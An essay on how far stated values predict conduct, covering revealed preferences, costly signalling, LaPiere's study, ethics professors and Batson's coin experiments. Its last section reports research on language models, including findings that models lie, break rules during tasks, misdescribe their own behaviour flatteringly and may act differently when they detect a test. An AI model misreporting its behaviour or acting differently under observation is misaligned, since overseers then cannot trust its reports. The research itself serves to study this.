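But the amoralist probably doesn't *hold* the value he sincerely states. Most theories of valuing require some readiness to act, and only those that rely on judgement alone allow someone to hold a value that never moves him. So if a healthy person has had many easy opportunities to act on a stated value and has never felt inclined to take one, we can usually conclude that he does not hold it, without first settling the dispute about internalism.

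### Why a single action does not identify a value

What people do can be as hard to interpret as what they fail to do. Hare notes that decisions usually combine a principle with a belief about the facts. Someone who holds back a remark because it is false acts on a principle against saying false things, but he must also know that the remark is false. If he had made the remark, he might have lacked the principle, or he might have held it and not known that the remark was false.

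Mellor uses a trip to the pub to show that actions depend on beliefs and desires together. A man who walks there at six may want a beer and believe that the pub is open, or he may dislike beer and believe that a friend who owes him money is inside. We cannot tell which from the walk alone. Similarly, we would see the long drives of the man with the troubled brother differently if we learned that he expected to inherit the brother's house.

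Economists have often tried to avoid guessing about people's minds by relying on revealed preferences, which are inferred from choices instead of statements. If a shopper buys tea when she could have had coffee for the same price, she has revealed a preference for tea.

The economist Amartya Sen criticised this approach in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools". *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes his complaint that economists expect a single preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, summarise what they think should be done and describe what they actually choose. Sen says that someone who had no use for distinctions between these roles "must be a bit of a fool".

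Sen illustrates the problem with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. When the first boy complains that this was unfair, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first says he would of course have taken the smaller one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. The first boy wanted the large apple but would have taken the small one out of politeness. Sen calls this kind of motive commitment, meaning that a person knowingly chooses something that is worse for them than an available alternative. An observer who inferred that the boy preferred small apples would be wrong about his tastes and would also overlook his politeness.

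Habit and constraint can mislead observers about a person's values. A man may keep buying a newspaper for years after he has stopped agreeing with it. A woman who takes the bus to work may care about the climate, or she may be unable to afford a car.

Several choices together can show a value that one choice alone would not. In another of Sen's examples, a dinner guest takes an apple if the basket contains two but declines if it contains only one. Her choices would be inconsistent if she cared only about whether an apple is better than nothing, but they make sense if she likes apples and thinks it is rude to take the last one.

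### What makes conduct strong evidence

An action is evidence that someone holds a value only to the extent that people who hold it are more likely to act that way than people who don't. Strong evidence therefore usually comes from actions that are hard to explain unless the person holds the value.

People often behave well for their reputation, so it matters whether anyone was watching. A councillor who picks up litter during a filmed visit to the park may care about the park or about votes. If he does the same thing alone at dawn, he is much less likely to be doing it for votes. An audience can also make people hide a value, as it did in Moscow in 1937, so private conduct is often better evidence of whether someone holds a value.

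Other people seldom see what someone does in private, and even anonymous good deeds can have an audience. Brusse, Handfield and Zollman (2022), in *Explaining costly religious practices*, mention a suggestion that anonymous donations may also be signals. This could work if a few close friends find out and are all the more impressed. People may also want to impress themselves. Helen, who is proud of never having refused a request for help, might make an anonymous gift mainly to keep thinking of herself as generous.

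It also helps to see how someone behaves in different situations. If the councillor picks up litter every morning, he may just do so out of habit on his walk. But if he also votes against selling part of the park to a developer who supports his party, and spends a wet Saturday replanting trees, it is simpler to suppose that he cares about the park than to find a separate explanation for each action. A change in circumstances can be just as informative. If the woman who takes the bus gets a large pay rise and still doesn't buy a car, poverty no longer explains her choice.

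Emotions can reveal values that people have no opportunity to act on. If the woman who stopped helping the sick and poor is miserable when she hears that her old clinic has closed, she still has at least one of the dispositions that Sripada thinks make up a care. If she feels nothing, she may have kept only her opinion about what people ought to do.

But people can display feelings to impress others, just as they can display generosity. Brusse and colleagues cite work that explains grief and regret as costly signals. Feelings that surprise the person who has them are probably better evidence. Rafael, who thought professional sport was a waste of time, had no obvious reason to fake his frustration when Spain scored.

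When someone fails to live up to a value, guilt can help us tell whether they were weak or didn't care. A woman who values honesty but lies to a colleague under pressure will probably feel bad afterwards. However, guilt may only show which rules a person has absorbed, as when Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about protecting Jim, who is escaping slavery.

Repair is usually stronger evidence than guilt, because it takes effort and addresses the harm. If the woman admits the lie to her colleague on Monday, he has better reason to think she values honesty than if she had only felt guilty over the weekend. Huck, by contrast, never goes after the slave hunters to correct what he told them.

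### What a costly action signals

People are also impressed by actions that require sacrifice. Theorists of costly signalling have used this to explain why religious communities practise painful or expensive rituals. *Religion and Morality* describes their view that rituals are a hard-to-fake sign of commitment to the group, for which people may give up time, labour, money, goods or health.

According to Brusse and colleagues, however, it isn't the cost itself that makes a signal reliable. What matters is that sending it is worthwhile for people who have the trait and not for people who lack it. Let *b* be the benefit of sending the signal and *c* its cost, with H for people who hold the value and N for people who do not. The signal separates the two groups if

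*b*_H − *c*_H > 0 > *b*_N − *c*_N.

Suppose a housing cooperative requires applicants to spend ten weekends repairing its roof. The work is equally tiresome for everyone, and we can count it as a loss of 5. Membership is worth 8 to someone who values communal living and plans to stay for years, but only 3 to someone who wants a cheap room for a few months. The first applicant gains 3 by doing the work, while the second would lose 2 and so looks elsewhere. The members can then reasonably infer that anyone who finishes the roof values communal living. But if rents in the city rise so much that the room is worth 6 to the short-term applicant, both will do the work. It is as tiresome as before, but the members can no longer use it to tell which applicants value communal living.

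This example also shows how a religious display can signal belief even when it costs believers and nonbelievers the same. Putting £20 in a collection plate costs both of them £20, but Brusse and colleagues argue that the benefits can differ, because a place in the congregation is worth more to someone who wants to live by its rules. They are replying to the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argued that signalling theory requires religious displays to cost nonbelievers more, a requirement that seems implausible.

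A signal can be reliable even when it places little burden on the people who send it. Brusse and colleagues give the example of a gang tattoo, which causes no trouble for a member who stays loyal but might lead other gangs to kill him if he tried to leave and join them, so only someone who intends to stay has good reason to get one.

Sacrifice can also mislead observers about *which* value someone holds. An employee who gives up every weekend to work for a charity may do it for the cause, for a promotion or to get away from an unhappy marriage. The sacrifice is strong evidence that something matters to her, but we need other evidence, such as what she does after the promotion, to find out what it is.

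### Henrich's credibility-enhancing displays

Henrich proposed a different explanation of costly practices in 2009. Credibility-enhancing displays, or CREDs, are actions that indicate how committed someone is to what they say. In Henrich's example, a person claims that blue mushrooms are safe to eat. If she eats one herself, she gives observers a much better reason to think she believes it, because anyone who thought the mushrooms were poisonous would be taking a serious risk. (As with the trip to the pub, this assumes something about her desires, in this case that she wants to live.)

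Signalling theory explains how observers can identify people who really have a trait, whereas Henrich assumes that observers trust people who act on what they say and uses this to explain how beliefs and practices spread together. In his model, once enough people hold a belief and follow the burdensome practice it justifies, everyone else eventually adopts both.

Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues, in *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods*, tested this idea in Connecticut. Between 2012 and 2015, volunteer "solar ambassadors" encouraged residents of their towns to install solar panels through a programme. About a third of the ambassadors used the programme to install panels on their own homes. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Doing good by doing right* reports that these ambassadors recruited nearly 63 per cent more participants than the others, across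 58 towns. A near-final draft of the study gives a difference of 38 per cent across 56 towns, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Enthusiastic ambassadors might have been both better recruiters and more likely to install panels. To account for this, the researchers used the fact that some ambassadors' homes were unsuitable for solar power, for instance because their roofs got too little sun, which presumably has nothing to do with the owner's enthusiasm. The analysis implies that these ambassadors recruited fewer people because they had no panels. If so, some may have lost credibility because of a constraint that was not evidence of what they believed. They may also have been less persuasive because they had no experience of their own to describe.

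The researchers then ran three online experiments. In the first, 200 people read an ambassador's appeal and learned whether he had installed panels himself. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to install panels. The average rating was 5.06 if he had installed them and 3.97 if he had not. Statistically, participants' views about what the ambassador believed accounted for almost all of this difference.

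In the second experiment, 399 people also read that they had overheard the ambassador giving his opinion in confidence. The average rating was 4.89 when he had no panels but privately praised solar power, and 2.46 when he had panels but privately doubted their benefits. So the participants gave more weight to what he said in private than to what he did in public. This is reasonable if they thought he might have bought the panels to help the campaign, whereas he had no apparent reason to lie in confidence.

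Ishii and Watanabe (2024), in *Cultural transmission and religious belief*, looked for a similar effect of parents on their children. They analysed survey answers from 8,900 people born between 1971 and 1981 in about 40 countries and regions. The odds of believing in God were 2.89 times as high for people whose fathers had attended religious services at least weekly, and 1.81 times as high for those whose mothers had. If someone would otherwise have had an even chance of believing, an odds ratio of 2.89 means a probability of about 74 per cent. Among people born in the 1980s, the mother's attendance had the stronger association with belief.

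These results are consistent with Henrich's theory. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* describes another cross-cultural study in which parents' religious displays predicted supernatural belief better than thinking style did. But devout parents also teach their children about religion and take them to services, and believers may remember their parents as more devout than they actually were.

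The evidence about credibility-enhancing displays (CREDs) is strongest on what persuades people. It is much weaker evidence that effort or sacrifice reveals what someone believes or values, because observers can be wrong. A father might attend services every week for the companionship, and his children might still grow up believing in God.

### An example with invented numbers

Bayes's theorem tells us how far a piece of evidence should change an observer's mind. In this example, all the numbers are invented. A recruit at another firm has no idea whether his new manager values candour, so he gives it a probability of 0.5. She then tells him that she does. He thinks 90 per cent of managers who value candour would say this, but so would 60 per cent of those who do not. The probability that she values it is now

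(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

This is only a small increase, because most managers would praise candour whether or not they valued it.

Later she has a senior post to fill, and one of the candidates is an engineer who publicly exposed an expensive mistake of hers. The recruit thinks 30 per cent of managers who value candour would promote the engineer, compared with 3 per cent of the others. If she does it, the probability rises to

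(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.03) ≈ 0.94.

If she does not, it falls only to

(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.97) ≈ 0.52.

The promotion would be strong evidence, but its absence tells him little, because most managers who value candour would not go that far either.

By contrast, failing to take an easy action is stronger evidence than taking it. Suppose someone points out a wrong date on the manager's slide. The recruit thinks 95 per cent of managers who value candour would accept the correction politely, as would 60 per cent of those who do not. If she accepts it politely, he learns little, but if she snaps at the person, he has good reason to doubt her claim to value candour.

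| What the manager does after praising candour | Probability if she values it | Probability if she does not | Probability that she values it (0.60 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes the critic | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Does not promote the critic | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| Accepts a small correction politely | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Snaps at the person who corrected her | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

These calculations assume that, among managers who value candour, those who say so are no more likely to promote the critic than those who don't, and that the same is true among managers who don't value it. This is probably false. A manager who has praised candour without valuing it has a reason to promote the critic, because she doesn't want to look like a hypocrite. If that raised the probability of such a manager promoting the critic from 0.03 to 0.10, the recruit's probability that the manager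 values candour would be 0.82 after the promotion, instead of 0.94.

The assumption matters more as evidence accumulates. If the manager passed over ten critics for ten different posts, and these decisions were independent in the same sense, the probability that she values candour would fall from 0.6 to about 0.05. But if head office had made all ten appointments without consulting her, the recruit would have learned nothing about her from them.

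## How well do stated values predict what agents do?

The recruit had to guess how many managers who praise candour also practise it. Researchers have tried to answer similar questions by asking people what they think or value and comparing the answers with what they do. They usually report the result as a correlation, where 0 means the answers don't help to predict conduct at all and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

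### LaPiere's letter to hotels and restaurants

In 1931 the Stanford sociologist Richard LaPiere toured the United States with two Chinese students (retold as a comic strip in Fetter-Vorm's *Attitudes vs. Actions*, 2017). Because prejudice against Asians was widespread, LaPiere expected hotels and restaurants to turn the students away, but only one of the 251 they visited did. Six months later he wrote to all of them to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no.

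The study has serious flaws. About half of the establishments never answered, and the person who opened the letter may not have been the one who had served the students. The letter also asked about a whole race, whereas the desk clerks had met two particular people with a white professor. Even a thoroughly prejudiced clerk could have wanted to avoid a scene in the lobby. The good service is therefore weak evidence that the staff were tolerant, and the letters are weak evidence of how they would treat a guest in person.

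*Attitudes versus actions* (Dockery and Bedeian, 1989) says that later writers often misread LaPiere as showing that attitudes and behaviour diverge. On its reading, LaPiere took an attitude to be a tendency to act in a certain way, and found a mismatch between people's true attitudes and what a questionnaire measures. This definition is close to the dispositionalist view of belief. Its drawback is that it links attitudes to actions by definition, so how well one predicts the other is no longer an open question.

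*The Seminal Contribution of Richard LaPiere’s Attitudes vs Actions (1934) Research Study* (2010) credits LaPiere with opening social psychology to field research and notes that nobody could repeat his 1934 study today.

### The average correlation is small

*Understanding Belief-Behavior Correspondence* (Granados Samayoa and Albarracín, 2025) reports a synthesis of earlier meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies). The average correlation between people's beliefs and behaviour was 0.11 for health, 0.07 for the environment and 0.17 for behaviour of all kinds.

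These correlations are small. If half of a population held a belief and half performed the matching action, a correlation of 0.17 would mean that 58.5 per cent of the believers performed it, compared with 41.5 per cent of everyone else. With a correlation of 0.07, the figures would be 53.5 and 46.5 per cent.

The synthesis covers beliefs, and many of the beliefs researchers study have little to do with a person's values. For example, someone can accept that the climate is changing and not care. Values might therefore predict conduct better than these averages suggest.

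A weak correlation between stated values and behavior doesn't show that people were insincere, or even that their beliefs had no influence. Granados Samayoa and Albarracín point out that whether people follow health advice depends mainly on their access to health services. If a woman believes in screening but isn't screened because the nearest clinic is three hours away, she lowers the correlation even though she reported her belief accurately.

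The correlation between stated values and behaviour is also lower when the behaviour is rare. Many of the people who stormed the US Capitol in January 2021 believed that a "deep state" had conspired against Donald Trump, but many more Americans with similar views stayed at home. In a hypothetical population where 30 per cent held such a belief and one believer in 10,000 acted on it, the correlation between belief and action would be only about 0.01, even if nobody else acted.

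### Do ethics professors act on their stated views?

If thinking about values brings conduct into line with them, we would expect professional ethicists to act on theirs. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) tested this with a survey in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, which they published in 2014 as *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*. They wrote to 980 professors at universities in five American states, and 573 replied: 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments.

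The professors rated actions such as donating blood on a scale from 1 (very morally bad) to 9 (very morally good), and then described their own behaviour. Schwitzgebel and Rust could check some of these descriptions against voting records and the membership list of the American Philosophical Association. To check others, they sent the professors up to three emails that appeared to come from students.

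Opinions differed most about eating the meat of mammals.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating it as morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Said they never ate it | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Said they had eaten it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |

The ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to say that eating meat was bad, but not much less likely to have eaten it at dinner the evening before. Opinions still predicted behaviour to some extent. Across the three groups, 27 per cent of those who thought eating meat was bad had eaten it that evening, compared with 47 per cent of the rest.

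On other questions, no group was consistently better at acting on its views. The correlation between opinions about voting and how often people voted was 0.36 for ethicists, 0.14 for other philosophers and 0.01 for other professors. On charity, ethicists' opinions predicted what they said they gave less well than the other groups' opinions did. When Schwitzgebel and Rust combined all the measures, the correlation between ratings and behaviour was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for other professors, and these differences could easily be due to chance. In an overview of their research, *The Behavior of Ethicists*, they conclude that ethicists are neither more nor less likely than other professors to act on the moral attitudes they express.

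Professors' responses to test emails show that people's own reports of what they do can be misleading. More than four in five professors thought it was bad not to answer students consistently, and about half said they answered every email. Of the 122 who said this and received all three test emails, only 31 per cent answered all three.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Moral rating and the share of emails they said they answered | Correlation of 0.26 |
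| Share they said they answered and replies to the test emails | Correlation of 0.14 |
| Moral rating and replies to the test emails | 63% answered by those who thought ignoring students was bad, 61% by the rest |

Valuing responsiveness seems to have made the professors more likely to say that they were responsive, without making them more responsive. If Schwitzgebel and Rust had only asked them about their behaviour, they would have concluded that valuing responsiveness makes people somewhat more responsive. A few professors explained later that they had taken "student" to mean a student whose name they recognised, which may excuse some of the inaccurate answers. Others probably believed what they wrote. Someone who forgets the emails she never opened can sincerely say that she answers every email.

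A strong correlation between stated values and behaviour wouldn't prove that the values guide the behaviour. Schwitzgebel and Rust note that reflective people might change their principles to fit what they do. For example, an ethicist who enjoys steak could construct an argument that eating it is harmless, which would make their principles consistent with their behaviour.

Other researchers have repeated the survey elsewhere. *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (Hou, Ding and Yu, 2022) reports that Schönegger and Wagner found much the same in German-speaking countries, where ethicists behaved no better than other academics on average. The exception was vegetarianism, on which ethicists held stricter views and reported acting on them. Hou and colleagues' own survey in mainland China found no significant difference between the groups' attitudes on most issues, but ethicists held stricter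 views on eating meat and paying academic membership fees, and their reported behavior matched those views.

These later studies rely on self-reports, and fewer people answered them. The response rate was 58 per cent in the United States, 29.5 per cent in the German-speaking countries and 8 per cent in China. The surveys asked about replying to emails, among other things, so the people who responded are unlikely to be typical. Still, it would be a strange coincidence if ethicists had a large advantage and it appeared in none of these very different samples.

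Ethical argument can change what people do, at least for a while. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior* describes a study by Schwitzgebel, Brad Cokelet and Peter Singer of students who attended a class on the ethics of eating animals. Meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent of their meal-plan spending and did not rise again during the two months of data. Spending records are better evidence than a survey because they leave less room for flattering memories. The professors may have heard these arguments so long ago that any effect on them is over.

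### Asking about the act itself

Schwitzgebel and Rust asked professors about charity in two ways. The professors' ratings of how good it is to give away 10 per cent of one's income did not correlate with how much they said they had given the previous year. But the percentage they said the typical professor *should* give did correlate with their own reported giving, at 0.33 for ethicists, 0.46 for other philosophers and 0.62 for other professors.

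One reason is that almost everyone approves of giving away a tenth of one's income, so knowing that a professor approves of it tells us little about that professor. The second question is also about the same behaviour the researchers went on to measure, in the same units. A professor who thinks giving is admirable may give nothing and feel no conflict, because admirable things are often optional. If he says that professors ought to give 5 per cent, we can compare his own donations with that standard.

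Some of the improvement is probably not real, though. A professor who can't remember what he gave may repeat the "5 per cent" he has just written. Nobody checked the donations, and the emails suggest that the correlation might have been weaker if someone had.

The psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein drew a related distinction between beliefs about an object, such as a car, and beliefs about a behaviour, such as buying it. Granados Samayoa and Albarracín accept this distinction and propose that a belief leads to an action only when the person draws an inference from the belief to the action. People are more likely to draw this inference when they are deciding what to do than when they are just gathering information, and when there are fewer steps between the belief and the action.

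They sort beliefs into three kinds with this in mind.

| Kind of belief | What it claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Something exists or is real | Climate change is happening |
| Descriptive | Something has a certain quality | The vaccine is safe |
| Outcome | Something produces a certain result | Getting vaccinated will protect my family |

Someone who believes getting vaccinated will protect her family needs only one more step to decide to book an appointment. A person who believes climate change is happening still has to work out what causes it, which of their habits contribute, and whether changing one of them would help, and they may stop thinking about it at any point. The theory predicts that distraction and tiredness will interrupt long chains of reasoning more often than short ones. It is still a proposal, and the small average correlations it is meant to explain are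 also consistent with simpler explanations, such as that people lack the time or money to act.

Someone like Helen may sincerely value generosity and still rarely give anything away. Before she acts on that value, she has to notice that her cousin is short of money, see this as an occasion for generosity and conclude that she should help. She avoids noticing by not answering the phone. Her answer to the question of whether people should help relatives who can't pay their rent would probably predict her conduct better than her general support for generosity.

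Researchers can match statements and actions in the opposite direction, by comparing a general value with a long record of conduct instead of a single act. Whether a woman gives blood this month depends on her iron levels and her diary as well as on her concern for others. Over many different acts, these accidents tend to cancel out. If a value has a correlation of *r* with each of *k* acts, and the acts have nothing else in common, its correlation with the total is

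*r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*²).

A value that correlates at only 0.2 with any one act would correlate at 0.54 with a record of ten such acts, and at 0.67 with a record of twenty, if the acts had nothing else in common. Real acts usually have other things in common, such as needing free time, so the gain would be smaller. Schwitzgebel and Rust's combined figures don't show this gain, because they average separate comparisons of one opinion with one behaviour. Their low correlations are therefore compatible with a closer link between a professor's general concern for others and how that professor lives.

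### Batson's coin

The professors' failures mostly had no consequences for them when they answered the survey. *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson et al., 1997) tested what people do when being fair means giving something up. Female undergraduates divided two tasks, one attractive and one dull, between themselves and another participant. In the first study, which did not mention morality, 16 of 20 gave themselves the attractive task.

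In a later version, participants could toss a coin to decide. Ten of the 20 did, and nine of them took the better task, as did nine of the ten who did not toss. The chance of a fair coin favouring the person tossing it at least nine times out of ten is about 1 per cent, so several of them must have ignored the result or found a reason to toss again. People who tossed the coin also tended to rate their decision as more moral than people who took the better task without tossing it.

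*Moral Hypocrisy: Appearing Moral to Oneself Without Being So* examined how people manage this. One possibility was that they decided after the flip that heads had meant whatever suited them, but clearly labelling the coin did not make the results any fairer. Making people self-aware did, apparently because they then compared their behaviour with their own standards. This worked only if something had already brought those standards to mind. Otherwise, self-awareness led people to adjust their standards to fit their behaviour, and they acted less morally. A survey given at that point would have found close agreement between their values and their behaviour.

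About half of the people who toss a fair coin will win honestly and can rightly feel good about it. Batson, Thompson and Chen's *Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives* checked whether these honest winners explained the high moral ratings and found no support for the idea.

The early experiments were very small, but a separate team, Lönnqvist, Irlenbusch and Walkowitz (2014), found a similar pattern with 256 people in *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* They used a game in which one player divides money with another. People were willing to let a coin decide only if they could fudge the result. This suggests that some of them knew in advance what they would do, which makes self-deception a less likely explanation.

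Earlier research on moral hypocrisy reported that people forgive wrongdoing more readily in members of their own group. *Preregistered Replication and Extension of “Moral Hypocrisy”* tested this in two experiments with about 600 Americans each, and FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy*, an entry in a database of replications, records that the original result did not recur. Batson's coin-flip effect is different, but this failed replication is a reason to want larger studies of it too.

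Sie (2015) reads the experiments as showing that people care so much about morality that they deceive themselves about their motives or misjudge what they ought to do. Sie finds this more interesting than the interpretation that people care about looking fair and not about being fair. Lönnqvist and colleagues' result counts against self-deception in some cases, but Sie's reading explains why anyone tosses the coin. A woman who cared only about getting the better task could have taken it at once, as nine people did. If she tosses a coin and then ignores the result, she seems to care a little about fairness, though less than about the task.

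### Would friends predict better?

If people misreport their own conduct, others might report it more accurately. The psychologist Simine Vazire tested this in *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010). She had 165 participants rate their own personalities and had four friends and up to four strangers rate each of them. She then compared these ratings with each participant's results on a series of behavioural tests.

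Who judged best depended on the trait. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and similar traits, which others can't easily see. Friends were the best judges of intelligence and creativity, which people badly want to have. Everyone, including the strangers, did about equally well on traits like talkativeness, which are easy to see and few people mind admitting to.

Vazire measured traits, so applying her results to values is an extrapolation. Like intelligence, generosity and candour are qualities that people want to think they have and that others can observe in their behaviour. We would therefore expect Helen's cousin to judge her generosity better than she does, and the manager's staff to know better than the manager how she takes criticism. A hidden value, such as the Muscovite's opposition to the purges, is more like anxiety, because friends would see little evidence of it.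 The best evidence available would be what the person says about it somewhere safe.

### The same test on language models

Researchers have recently compared the stated and revealed preferences of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The stated preferences are answers to general questions, and the revealed ones are mostly choices in situations the researchers describe. Both are usually text, so many of these studies are more like a comparison of two parts of a questionnaire than like LaPiere's tour. A gap between stated and revealed preferences doesn't by itself show that the stated preference was insincere, because that depends on what the model believes, if it believes anything, and these studies don't settle that.

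In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models 23 general questions, each worded ten ways, and then gave them related choices in concrete situations. They measured how much the probability of favouring a principle changed between the general questions and the concrete choices. A model that endorsed a principle in nine of ten wordings but followed it in five of ten situations would have a deviation of 0.4. The average deviation was 0.37 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since replaced by newer models. The researchers excluded Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet because about 84 per cent of its answers to the general questions were neutral.

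Some of these deviations are not inconsistencies. GPT-4.1 answered that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to have a driverless car swerve into one person to spare five, but not into two. Gu and colleagues count the second choice as a deviation, although the general answer does not imply that two deaths would be acceptable. Another of their general questions is whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner, which concerns human behaviour, not the model's values.

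Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that how well a model's stated values predict its choices depends heavily on which answers researchers allow. They had 24 models rank 16 values, first by comparing them in the abstract and then by choosing between actions in moral dilemmas. When a model had to pick a side every time, the two rankings often agreed poorly. Agreement rose when the model could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract comparisons, with the correlation in one model going from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Those options filtered out comparisons on which the model had no firm preference, and the remaining ones better predicted its choices. But when the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so nearly every time, which left too few choices to rank the values reliably, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

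A model may explain its choices inaccurately even when those choices are predictable. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models from four families choose between options, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety and two other features. They used each model's past choices to work out how much weight it gave each feature. These weights predicted 80.4 per cent of its choices in new cases. But the feature the model named as most important matched the most important feature according to the weights only 61.0 per cent of the time.

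Some of these mismatches were near ties between two features. To see which feature mattered more, Freedman and Toni removed one feature at a time from the description in 314 cases of disagreement. Removing the feature the model had named changed its choice in 36.0 per cent of cases, while removing the one identified by the weights changed it in 59.2 per cent. They call the regularities "superficial beliefs", drawing on Schwitzgebel's account of belief, and stress that their evidence covers only simple, artificial choices.

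A model's description of itself could be fairly accurate and still contain no self-knowledge, if it would fit any other model equally well. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested for this with 12 model versions and nine sets of behavioural tests, which covered things like abandoning a correct answer under pressure, lying, and breaking rules during a task. They measured how often each model did these things in different situations and looked for the best way to predict these rates.

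| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its answers about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answers about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answers about capable AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

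Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI in general, and the larger models did not clearly do better. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. Given only a description, the models estimated their own rate of harmful behaviour at about 15 percentage points below that of a generic AI agent.

These correlations can't be compared with those for the professors, because Schwitzgebel and Rust asked whether people who value something more also do it more, while Blandfort and Pawar asked whether a model can predict in which situations it will misbehave. Blandfort and Pawar also acknowledge that they can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting, and that a model that detects a test might behave differently outside it. On some tests, the models behaved so similarly that there was little self-knowledge specific to any one model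 to measure. But on others the models differed a good deal, and their self-reports didn't reliably reflect those differences either.

Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey had no control comparing professors' self-reports with their estimates for other people. They could have asked each professor what share of student emails a typical colleague answers, then checked whether that estimate or the professor's self-report was closer to the professor's own record.
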